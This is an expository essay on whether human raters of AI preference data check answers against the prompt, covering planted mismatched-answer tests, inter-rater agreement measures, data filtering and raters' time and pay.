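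Partial matching predicts which mistakes raters will miss even with the prompt on the screen. A list of common side effects matches "side effects" and "ibuprofen" but not "mean I should stop". A rater who skims the prompt and remembers only "ibuprofen side effects" will find nothing wrong with the list. Rogers and Norton have a similar worry about television debates, where the on-screen caption is often as vague as "the economy". They suspect that such captions could make dodging easier, because an answer can fit the caption without answering the question. An answer that opens by repeating the prompt's main words might reassure a rater, much as the debater's "I am glad you asked me about this" may have reassured his listeners.

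Long prompts and answers make it harder to notice that an answer addresses a different question. A prompt may run to several paragraphs, with a decisive condition in the middle, and be followed by two page-long answers. By the second answer, the prompt may have scrolled out of sight, and a rater who doesn't go back to it is relying on memory, as the debate listeners were.

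## Tests that plant a mismatched answer

Researchers can test whether raters check the prompt by showing a rater a prompt with two answers, one written for that prompt and one written for a different prompt. The mismatched answer is a distractor, and its only fault may be that it doesn't address the prompt shown. The researchers know which prompt each answer was written for, so they can mark the rater's choice as right or wrong without asking an expert.

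A rater who ignores the prompt can still choose by length, polish or some other prompt-free quality. If the two answers are about equal in these respects, that rater will pick the distractor half the time, so the score for no checking at all is 50%, not zero. Suppose raters check the prompt on a share $c$ of the pairs and always catch the mismatch when they do, and that they choose at random on the other pairs. Their chance of choosing the right answer is then

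$$c + \frac{1 - c}{2} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

so a score of 75% would mean that they checked only half of the pairs. If the distractor is the more polished answer, raters who ignore the prompt will tend to prefer it, and the score can drop below 50%.

A mismatched answer should be harder to spot when the prompt it was written for is similar to the prompt shown. Rogers and Norton's debate listeners likewise misidentified the question more often when it was similar to the one being answered. Three studies from 2023 planted mismatched answers, and they differed in their raters and in how similar the two prompts were.

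### Paid raters and a distractor from the same model

Only Hosking and colleagues tested ordinary paid raters. Their prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a description of a product from its specification, or instructions for a task, such as making sloe gin. Four language models supplied answers, and the researchers added each dataset's reference answers. *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (Hosking, 2024) describes the raters as native English speakers from Britain and the United States who had completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific.

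One group of raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important, for 30 pence a pair. Another group marked which of ten types of error each answer contained and then gave an overall score, for 60 pence a pair. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour. Both groups had instructions to read the whole prompt before the answers, so that they knew what the chatbot ought to do, and to imagine being its user.

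The researchers mixed normal pairs with some in which both answers came from the same model but one responded to a different prompt. Using one model kept the style similar, so a rater who skipped the prompt would have had little reason to prefer either answer. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time. By the formula above, 97% would correspond to checking the prompt on 94% of pairs. The true share may be slightly higher, because tied scores would count as misses.

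Hosking and colleagues used these pairs as an attention check and concluded that the vast majority of raters were paying attention, which seems fair. Whether the raters would also have caught a subtler mismatch depends on how the researchers chose the other prompt. They describe it only as a different input in the 2023 paper, and Hosking does the same in his later account. If the researchers chose it at random, a question about sloe gin might have appeared with instructions for baking a banana cake, which raters could have rejected after one glance at the prompt. A random choice could occasionally have produced two similar products or two articles on the same event, but there is no sign that the researchers looked for such pairs.

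They also don't report how many distractor pairs they used, or whether the 97% comes from raters who gave only an overall score, raters who marked errors, or both. The group matters because the raters who marked errors had to decide whether each answer went off topic, which would have reminded them to check.

### How a mismatch affects other marks

The raters who marked errors were right to mark distractors as irrelevant and as misrepresenting the request more often than normal answers. They were also right not to mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked distractors more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, since an accurate recipe for sloe gin is still accurate when someone has asked about cake. The instructions told raters to pass an answer on both points if its information was correct but irrelevant.

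Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an impression of an answer and let it influence every later mark. Raters may also have had another reason to mark extra factual errors. If the prompt gives the specification of a kettle and the distractor describes a toaster with four slots, a rater who takes the description as a claim about the kettle will consider it false. But this wouldn't explain why raters thought that distractors contradicted themselves, so a bad first impression probably accounts for some of the extra marks.

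This matters to developers who collect separate marks for relevance and truth, because some of the errors marked as factual may be relevance errors. Raters might also miss a relevance error when an answer makes a good impression. We can't tell from the distractors whether this happens, because raters hardly ever preferred them.

In a follow-up experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked how well raters caught errors that models had made on their own. Excluding refusals, the raters marked relevance errors in 6.3% of answers to the unaltered prompts, while the researchers, who checked a subset carefully, marked them in 10.2%. The gap was much wider for factual errors, at 4.3% against 20.3%. The researchers also had the models write in four other styles, and in two of these the raters reported relevance errors more often than the researchers did. So these raters seem to have missed relevance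 errors less often than factual ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error across the unaltered prompts and all four styles. The raters and the researchers may also have marked different answers, even where their percentages were similar.

### Finding closer prompts

To make the mismatch harder to catch, researchers need prompts that resemble each other but require different answers. Two other teams found them automatically with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

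$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a set of 419 pairs called LLMBar to test LLM judges. For 134 of the pairs, they started with a prompt $I$ from a dataset $D$ and looked for a neighbour $I'$ in the same dataset:

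$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

This selects the prompt most similar to $I$ whose similarity is still below a limit $\epsilon$. Without the limit, the search could return a rephrasing of $I$, and the intended distractor would be a good answer to $I$.

The researchers then deliberately gave the distractor an advantage. A fairly weak model, an early LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answered the original prompt. The distractor was the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring prompt, written by a stronger OpenAI model or a person. A rater who picked the more polished answer would therefore tend to pick the wrong one.

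Next, Zeng and colleagues discarded the pairs that were easy for a machine to judge. Four judges built on ChatGPT compared the answers in both orders, giving eight votes, and the researchers dropped a pair if most votes were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed any without a clear winner.

One of their examples uses the prompt "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The search returned the neighbouring question "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The weak model answered the original prompt with 144, which is wrong, so the researchers changed it to 96. The distractor explains the method and gives the formula $6s^2$, but doesn't apply it to a side of 4. A rater who remembers only that the prompt was about the surface area of a cube could easily prefer the explanation to a bare number.

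For another 92 pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 write the neighbouring prompt. The correct answer to this new prompt had to look as much as possible like an answer to the original while being wrong for it. One original prompt asks how to start an interesting conversation with a stranger, and GPT-4's version asks how to end one politely. The researchers also wrote some pairs by hand. In one, the prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is a single sentence saying there was an independence referendum. The distractor is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, culture and independence movement that never mentions the vote.

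Some labels are open to dispute even after the manual check. One prompt asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means, and the distractor explains "bigger fish to fry". Zeng and colleagues count the distractor as wrong, which is correct if the prompt is read literally. But the familiar idiom is "bigger fish to fry", so a careful rater might decide that the asker misremembered it and prefer the distractor.

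Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a similar set, called Contrast Instructions, to test reward models. They took prompts from four existing datasets covering answering questions, translating, paraphrasing tweets and summarising articles. They paired prompts whose cosine similarity was between 0.75 and 0.9. Each item contains both prompts and the answer people had preferred for each.

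In one pair, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in "subtractive" colour models (which describe mixing inks), and the other asks for those in "additive" models (which describe mixing light). The subtractive primaries are cyan, magenta and yellow, and the additive primaries are red, green and blue. Both answers list three colours, so either looks right to someone who remembers only "three primary colors". The rater has to notice one adjective to choose correctly, but doesn't need to know about colour, because the answer about inks repeats the word "subtractive" from the prompt.

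Other items in Contrast Instructions are less clear, because Shen and colleagues built the set automatically and describe no manual check like the one for LLMBar. One pair is two tweets that both say EJ Manuel is the first quarterback to go in the American football draft. A paraphrase of either tweet would fit the other fairly well. To reject such a distractor, a rater must judge small differences in wording, so a rater who accepts it hasn't necessarily ignored the prompt.

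### How well the researchers themselves did

Zeng et al. and Shen et al. also had people judge their pairs, but those people were members of the research teams.

Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs of answers at random from LLMBar and asked two of the paper's authors which answer in each pair better followed the instruction. Neither rater had prepared the pairs or knew the correct choices. The two agreed on 75 of the 80 pairs (94%), including 57 of the 60 from the difficult part of the set (95%).

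These figures measure inter-rater agreement, so they don't directly show how often the authors were right. Two people can agree on the wrong answer. If each author was right with probability $a$, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1 - a)^2$$

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement of 95% then gives $a \approx 0.97$, assuming that they were right more often than wrong. Independence is a generous assumption for pairs that the researchers designed to mislead, since a tempting distractor could fool both people at once. Still, the researchers had already removed or rewritten unclear pairs, so high agreement probably does mean high accuracy.

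There is no separate figure for the pairs that came from neighbouring prompts. They make up 134 of the 319 difficult pairs, so a random sample of 60 would contain about 25 of them, which is too few for a precise estimate.

The question the authors answered probably helped them too, because it pointed them to the instruction. The same study found that this kind of guidance affected LLM judges. When asked simply to choose the better output for the instruction, GPT-4 chose correctly on 64.2% of the neighbouring-prompt pairs. Its score rose to 78.7% when the researchers added rules, the first of which was to prioritise whether the output carries out the instruction. The result comes from a 2023 model and may not transfer to people, but it shows that a judge can be capable of seeing a mismatch and still give it too little weight.

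On Contrast Instructions, three of the authors judged 100 randomly chosen items, and Shen and colleagues took the majority vote. Given a prompt, the authors picked the matching answer 82.8% of the time. Given an answer, they picked the matching prompt 81.7% of the time. A majority vote usually does better than its members. If each person is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be right with probability

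$$q^3 + 3q^2(1 - q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

which equals 82.8% when $q$ is about 74%. The three authors probably made some of the same mistakes, in which case each would have scored higher than 74% alone.

People who design a test of whether answers match prompts are very unlikely to forget to read the prompts, so their mistakes must have other causes, such as missing knowledge or pairs like the two tweets. The formula at the start of this section would convert 82.8% into checking on about two thirds of pairs, but only if raters who check always choose correctly. When the prompts are similar, a wrong choice doesn't show whether the rater skipped the prompt or read it and still chose wrongly.

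The scores for the four tasks are also puzzling. The authors scored 89% on translation, 83% on tweets, 81% on questions and 78% on summaries, yet summaries should be easy if the articles tell different stories. The example that Shen and colleagues print pairs an article about a woman left homeless by a storm with one about a couple who had nearly given up hope of having a child. Anyone who had read either article could tell their summaries apart. Other pairs may have been much closer, or the authors may have skimmed because the articles were long. The example also shows that an embedding model can rate two texts as similar, possibly because both are about losing hope, when a reader would find them quite different.

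The reward models did much worse than the people. Shen and colleagues trained the models from LLaMA-7B on the same four kinds of data. The models picked the matching answer 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On ordinary pairs from the same datasets, with two answers to one prompt, they picked the answer people preferred 75.6% of the time. Even after training on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, reward models reached only 64.2% on the mismatched pairs.

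These scores show that good results on ordinary pairs are poor evidence of checking the prompt, though they don't show how human raters behave. When both answers address the prompt, qualities that can be judged without reading it may be enough to predict which answer people prefer. A rater who judged only by those qualities could do well on ordinary pairs and fail only when one answer was mismatched.

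### Comparing the three tests

| | Hosking and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Paid workers on Prolific | Two of the researchers for each pair | Three of the researchers, by majority vote |
| What they judged | Overall quality, or ten types of error | Which answer better follows the instruction | Which answer matches the prompt (exact question unknown) |
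| Distance between prompts | Unknown, probably large | Small in the neighbouring-prompt pairs, with a manual check | Small according to an embedding model, with no manual check described |
| Result | Lower score for the distractor over 97% of the time | 95% agreement on 60 difficult pairs | 82.8% correct |
| What it can support | Paid raters reliably notice a distractor when it has little to do with the prompt | Careful readers who concentrate on the instruction usually agree about which answer follows it | Close mismatches can defeat even people who are looking for them, though some items are unclear |

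The results don't show that accuracy declines as the prompts get closer, because the raters, the questions and the measures also changed. The 95% is a rate of agreement, while the 82.8% is a rate of correct choices by a group. Zeng and colleagues also cleaned their pairs by hand, which could explain the entire difference.

The 97% rules out raters who never look at the prompt, but not raters who skim it for its subject. Someone who skims could catch nearly all of Hosking and colleagues' distractors and miss many of Zeng and colleagues'. Rejecting the banana cake requires knowing only that the prompt was about gin, while rejecting the formula for the cube requires remembering that the prompt gave a length. People who look closely can usually recognise an answer to a neighbouring question, but these studies don't establish that paid raters usually would, because paid raters may not look that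 closely.

Expecting a mismatch may also have helped the researchers. Every difficult pair in LLMBar contained an answer that failed to follow the instruction, and every item in Contrast Instructions contained a mismatch. The researchers presumably knew this, so they could keep looking until they found the fault. A paid rater who has just judged fifty pairs without a mismatch has no such reason to suspect the next one.

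### A test nobody seems to have run

None of the three studies covers the case that matters most for ordinary preference data, in which paid raters see answers to neighbouring questions and are told only to choose the better answer. A short search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study of this case. The search didn't cover journals or companies' own reports, so such a study may exist.

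The test would not be hard to build. Researchers could write a list of ibuprofen's warning signs and a list of its common side effects, and show the same two answers to two groups of raters. One group would see the question about when to stop taking the drug and the other the question about common side effects. Suppose that a share $c$ of the choices depend on the prompt and are correct, and that the remaining raters choose the warning signs with some fixed probability $s$, whatever the prompt is. The two groups would then choose the warning signs with probabilities

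$$P_{\text{stop}} = c + (1 - c)s \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{common}} = (1 - c)s$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves $c$. If 80% chose the warning signs under the question about stopping and 30% chose them under the question about common side effects, half of the choices would depend on the prompt. Any advantage that one list has in length or polish cancels out, which a test with only one of the prompts can't guarantee.

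The researchers would have to hide these pairs among many ordinary ones so that raters didn't start looking for mismatches. Some pairs should contain two answers to the neighbouring question, since a correct answer next to a distractor may alert the rater to the difference. The researchers could also vary what the asker wants instead of the subject. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), which used such pairs but not ordinary prompts, 156 people chose between replies that fitted a speaker's goal, such as being informative, and replies that did not.

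The closest recent study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), planted a different kind of error. Fifty Prolific workers chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per worker, that page showed the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. Workers failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

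Both answers responded to the same prompt and the switch came after the choice, so this test doesn't measure whether raters check the prompt. The workers could no longer see the two answers side by side, so they had to detect the switch from memory. Some probably noticed and didn't object. Wu found that 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the switches, and that some justifications fitted the worker's original choice better than the answer on the page.

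One of Wu's examples involves an answer that drifts from its question. The prompt asks why Lucifer is called the "morning star". Comparing two answers, a worker chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer under a heading that said it was the worker's choice. That answer states that Lucifer is a planet and one of the brightest objects in the night sky. It is wrong about Lucifer and closer to an answer to "What is the morning star?", but the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Because Wu selected this case as an illustration and the worker was told the answer was their own choice, the example doesn't show how often raters would accept such an answer unaided.

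## What agreement between raters shows

Most preference data contain no planted distractors, so developers usually can't mark a rater's choice as right or wrong. They can instead have several raters judge the same pair of answers and measure how often their choices match. But high agreement is weak evidence that raters read the prompt, because they can agree without reading it. They can also disagree after reading it closely.

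### Raw and corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Some of it comes from luck, since two people flipping coins would match half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for larger groups of raters.

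Suppose two raters never look at the prompt, and each independently picks the longer answer 90% of the time. They both pick the longer answer on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both pick the shorter one on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. If the longer answer is equally likely to be A or B, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

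Kappa corrects for raters' tendency to favour A or B, but not for a shared preference for longer answers. If a researcher labelled the same choices "longer" and "shorter" instead of A and B, chance agreement would rise to 82% and kappa would fall to 0. The researcher could then see that the agreement came from length, but this method works only for qualities that researchers have thought to measure.

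Careful raters can have a lower kappa than careless ones. If half of all careful raters take "What is a transformer?" to mean the electrical device and half take it to mean the neural network, two of them will choose the same answer half the time, which gives a kappa of 0.

When failures are rare, high agreement is weak evidence that raters checked carefully. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0, because anyone who accepted every pair would agree with the second person that often. The same could happen if developers asked raters whether each answer was relevant. If one answer in 200 is off-topic, two raters who mark everything relevant without reading will agree every time.

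### Figures from 2026

Recent agreement figures depend heavily on what raters judge. Raters compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), AI caregivers' replies to people with dementia in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), and the persuasiveness of arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), each rater instead saw one answer and decided whether it had one named fault.

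| Study | Raters and items | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | People comparing research ideas, with ties allowed | 44% gave the same verdict; 90% did not pick opposite winners | Not given |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters for each of 400 pairs of replies | Not given | Fleiss's kappa 0.52 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Two raters for each of 90 answers | 88.9% | Cohen's kappa 0.76 |
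| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | People comparing arguments, all of whom had passed two attention checks | 56% | Krippendorff's alpha 0.12 |

In the first row, the raters gave different verdicts 56% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time, so in most disagreements one rater chose a winner and the other declared a tie. In the last row, people who had shown that they were paying attention still agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, probably because persuasiveness is largely a matter of taste.

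The raters who looked for one named fault agreed most. They also had only one answer to judge and two verdicts to choose from, so the specific question may not fully explain their agreement. But other evidence also suggests that people agree fairly well on whether an answer did what the prompt asked. The researchers who judged LLMBar agreed on 95% of its difficult pairs. In *KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), 15 people with experience in language research wrote instructions for revising an answer and rated whether the model had followed them. *KIWI* reports high agreement on a three-way rating of good, neutral or bad, although the raters had no detailed guidelines. Even GPT-4, the best of the three models, fully followed only 59% of its instructions, so the raters can't have agreed just by approving everything.

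In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so they instead asked raters whether each reply was a reasonable next turn in the conversation. Five people judged each reply and also scored how closely it matched a human-written reply in content and style. Some of the replies were random, and these received the lowest marks, which suggests that raters generally noticed replies that didn't belong. However, raters saw the human-written reply beside each one, which showed them roughly what a suitable reply would say.

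### How filtering raises agreement

Developers calculated some of the highest agreement figures for ordinary preference data after removing disagreements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale that ran from one answer being much better to the other being much better. More than 6,400 people took part, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English.

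The 0.89 is a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. It penalizes two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers no more than two who prefer the same answer, one slightly and the other strongly. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when raters disagree quite often about which answer is better.

Before calculating agreement, Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements of each pair that were closest together. They dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart, or if anyone had marked neither answer as valid. If five people flipped coins to choose between A and B, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement from labels that contain no information. Filtering has a weaker effect on a six-point scale and with fewer raters, but it still raises agreement. Wang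 and colleagues credit the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for their high agreement.

Filtering out outliers can also remove the only rater who checked the answers against the prompt. Suppose four raters prefer a polished list of ibuprofen's common side effects, but a fifth prefers the other answer after noticing that the prompt asks which side effects mean the user should stop taking it. If the developer discards the fifth rating as an outlier, the remaining ratings unanimously support an answer that doesn't address the prompt.

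Older data show that agreement can be low before filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 people scored answers for helpfulness. Weighted kappa was initially 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after the researchers removed untrusted raters and kept the three closest scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded judgements and used the scores to infer which answer each person preferred. Weighted kappa for those preferences was 0.389. For MultiPref, where four people compared each pair directly, it was 0.268.

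Agreement was also modest in HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers made the same choice as its workers about 63% of the time, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

### Misread prompts and differing tastes

Low agreement would be less worrying if it came from taste. Zhang and colleagues make the best case that much of it does. They found opposing preferences, with at least one rater holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Besides underspecified prompts, they tagged these likely causes in the disagreements they read closely:

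| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

One disagreement could have several causes, and the three researchers who tagged the cases agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

None of Zhang and colleagues' ten categories of disagreement covers a rater who misread or skipped the prompt. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. A rater who chose the longer answer may have thought a gift buyer would want the extra advice, or may have liked its length without considering the question. Zhang and colleagues would tag the disagreement as being about length in either case. Their finding does suggest,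 though, that raters don't all share the fixed preference for longer answers that the 82% example assumes.

Raters' written reasons could help distinguish misreading from differences in taste. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters explained their choices, and a language model sorted the explanations. About 90% of the explanations mentioned factors close to the qualities the project was measuring, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers take this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance worked. It may also mean that raters knew which reasons they were supposed to give.

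A reason such as "clear and accurate" doesn't show that the rater read the prompt, but "it says when to stop taking the drug" does. A developer could also ask two raters who disagree to say what the user asked for. If they describe the same request, they probably differ in taste or in their knowledge of the subject. If they describe different requests, a third person can check whether the prompt is ambiguous or a rater misread it.

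### How consistent one rater is

Comparing a person's judgements with their own earlier ones removes differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair drawing on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that gap could be due to chance.

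These people had written the prompts, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of the changes. Some may have come to feel differently about an answer that used their personal details. The researchers had also chosen pairs with substantial differences, so the changes weren't limited to nearly identical answers.

Raters are more consistent when they only judge how similar two answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored similarity from 1 to 5. When they later saw a pair again with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. They also gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements of identical answers. But people can see that two answers are alike without reading the prompt, so this consistency doesn't show that they read it. Consistently choosing the same answer as better wouldn't show it either, since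 a rater could do that by always choosing the longer one.

Wu's experiment, described earlier, tested whether people recognise a choice they have just made. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, and workers failed to report 91% of the swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

The workers' justifications suggest that fewer of them were fooled than the 91% implies. The justification matched the answer the worker had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swapped trials, and the substituted answer in only 21%. Another 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the justifications, though Wu reports a manual check, so this breakdown is less certain than the count of reported switches.

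The study is a small preprint by a single author, and its setting differs from ordinary rating work. Many projects never ask for a written reason, and professional rating sites often keep both answers on the screen. The swaps also don't test whether people check prompts. A side result is more relevant to the quality of the ratings. The workers' own choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the labels themselves contain errors.

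### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for unstable judgements before combining raters' scores. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers out of 100, and found 44 cases where a rater gave identical answers to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. For the prompt "Hello", one person gave the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases.

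Two of their examples do concern relevance. In both, the model repeated the user's message word for word. One rater scored the first reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and the second reply received 91 and 50. Repeating the message doesn't help the user, so the 91 probably means that the rater either didn't read the reply or misunderstood the scale. Partial matching could also contribute, since no answer shares more words with the prompt than a copy of it. The researchers chose the 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, so these examples can't show how often raters make such mistakes.

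Their best-known result comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and counted raters as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme compared with random sets of their own ratings. According to the paper's main text, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports simulated votes by groups of five, in which 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

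The main text also says that filtering raised the average harm rating by more than 13 points. But that figure is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half should raise the overall average by only about half as much.

The people they removed may also not have been worse raters. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on the same theme will give varied ratings and may count as inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. These people rated the harmfulness of prompts and had no answers to judge, so the 18.6% is not an estimate of how many labels would change if developers removed raters who ignore the prompt.

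### Unreliability that affects relevance

An unstable or disputed rating is evidence about whether raters check relevance only if one answer clearly fails to address the prompt. A high score for an answer that just repeats the prompt meets that condition, but a changed score for "Hi there!" or a disagreement about the length of advice on necklaces does not.

When raters miss such failures, a majority vote can correct random errors but not shared ones. If five raters each choose correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be correct 84% of the time. But if the longer answer addresses a related question instead of the one asked, and each rater independently picks it 90% of the time because of its length, the majority will choose it 99% of the time and agreement will look high.

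A developer could look for shared errors by having a second group of raters judge the same pairs with the prompt hidden. If raters who see the prompt agree with each other much more often than with the second group, the prompt is affecting their choices. In the length example, both rates of agreement would be 82%. The comparison would work best on pairs where the less polished answer is the one that addresses the prompt, because on many ordinary pairs both groups would prefer the same answer.

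## Attention, time and pay in rating work

Picking the longer of two answers takes a second or two, while checking both against the prompt can take several minutes. Many raters work to a deadline or for a fixed sum per item.

### How long a check takes

To check an answer properly, a rater has to read the prompt, keep its conditions in mind while reading the answer, and go back to compare the two. The rater then does the same for the second answer before choosing. For Lambert's museum curator prompt, the rater has to count the artifacts in each answer, note five cultures and five periods, and look for repeats.

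Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. If a prompt has $w_p$ words and the answers have $w_1$ and $w_2$, reading everything once takes

$$T = \frac{w_p + w_1 + w_2}{238} \text{ minutes.}$$

The two MultiPref answers about gold and silver necklaces are 356 and 53 words long. Allowing 15 words for the prompt, reading it and both answers once takes about 1.8 minutes. Reading a 200-word prompt and two 400-word answers takes 4.2 minutes. Neither figure includes time to compare the answers.

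Raters often have less time than this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. They also mention one minute as an example of how long anonymous users may spend comparing chatbots. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence a pair for overall scores. If these raters earned the study's median of more than £13 an hour, a typical pair took them at most 83 seconds.

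| Rating task | Time per item | Words an average reader covers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes (limit) | 714 |
| Lawyers choosing between two answers (Yang and colleagues) | 1.92 minutes (median) | 457 |
| Overall scores for two answers (Hosking and colleagues) | 1.4 minutes at most (estimated from pay) | 330 |
| Anonymous users comparing chatbots (Wen and colleagues) | 1 minute (an example, not a measurement) | 238 |

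Some of Hosking and colleagues' prompts contained a whole news article, and an average reader could not finish a 400-word article in 83 seconds, let alone read two summaries of it as well. The raters still caught nearly all the planted distractors, which they could have done by skimming. Raters don't always need to read every word. A lawyer, for example, may find the decisive paragraph quickly and ignore the rest.

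A 15-word prompt takes about four seconds to read. Most of the effort goes into reading the answers and comparing them with the prompt. A hurried rater may therefore read the prompt but skip the comparison, and could miss that an answer addresses a similar but different question. When the prompt includes a long document, the rater may be tempted to skip part of the prompt too.

### Deadlines and pay

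Companies that buy data work often measure it by "average handling time", the time a given type of task requires. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the client has to agree to this figure, which determines the deadlines.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The union's affiliate for Alphabet workers ran the study with TechEquity. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Median pay was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

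The union campaigns for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Data work also includes jobs other than rating AI answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is among raters.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes similar pressure on Victoria, a communications expert who worked through a broker on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who rereads a long prompt risks not being paid for the task. This is one anonymous worker's account, and the article does not name the client.

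For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business, three of them on Google projects. They earned more per hour than in previous similar jobs but complained of erratic hours and a lack of training. Uber and Google did not respond to his requests for comment.

Pay varies widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, reports figures from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories. Mercor compiled the figures from job sites. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25, and work for licensed professionals pays $75 to $200. Other workers have described earning as little as €3 an hour.

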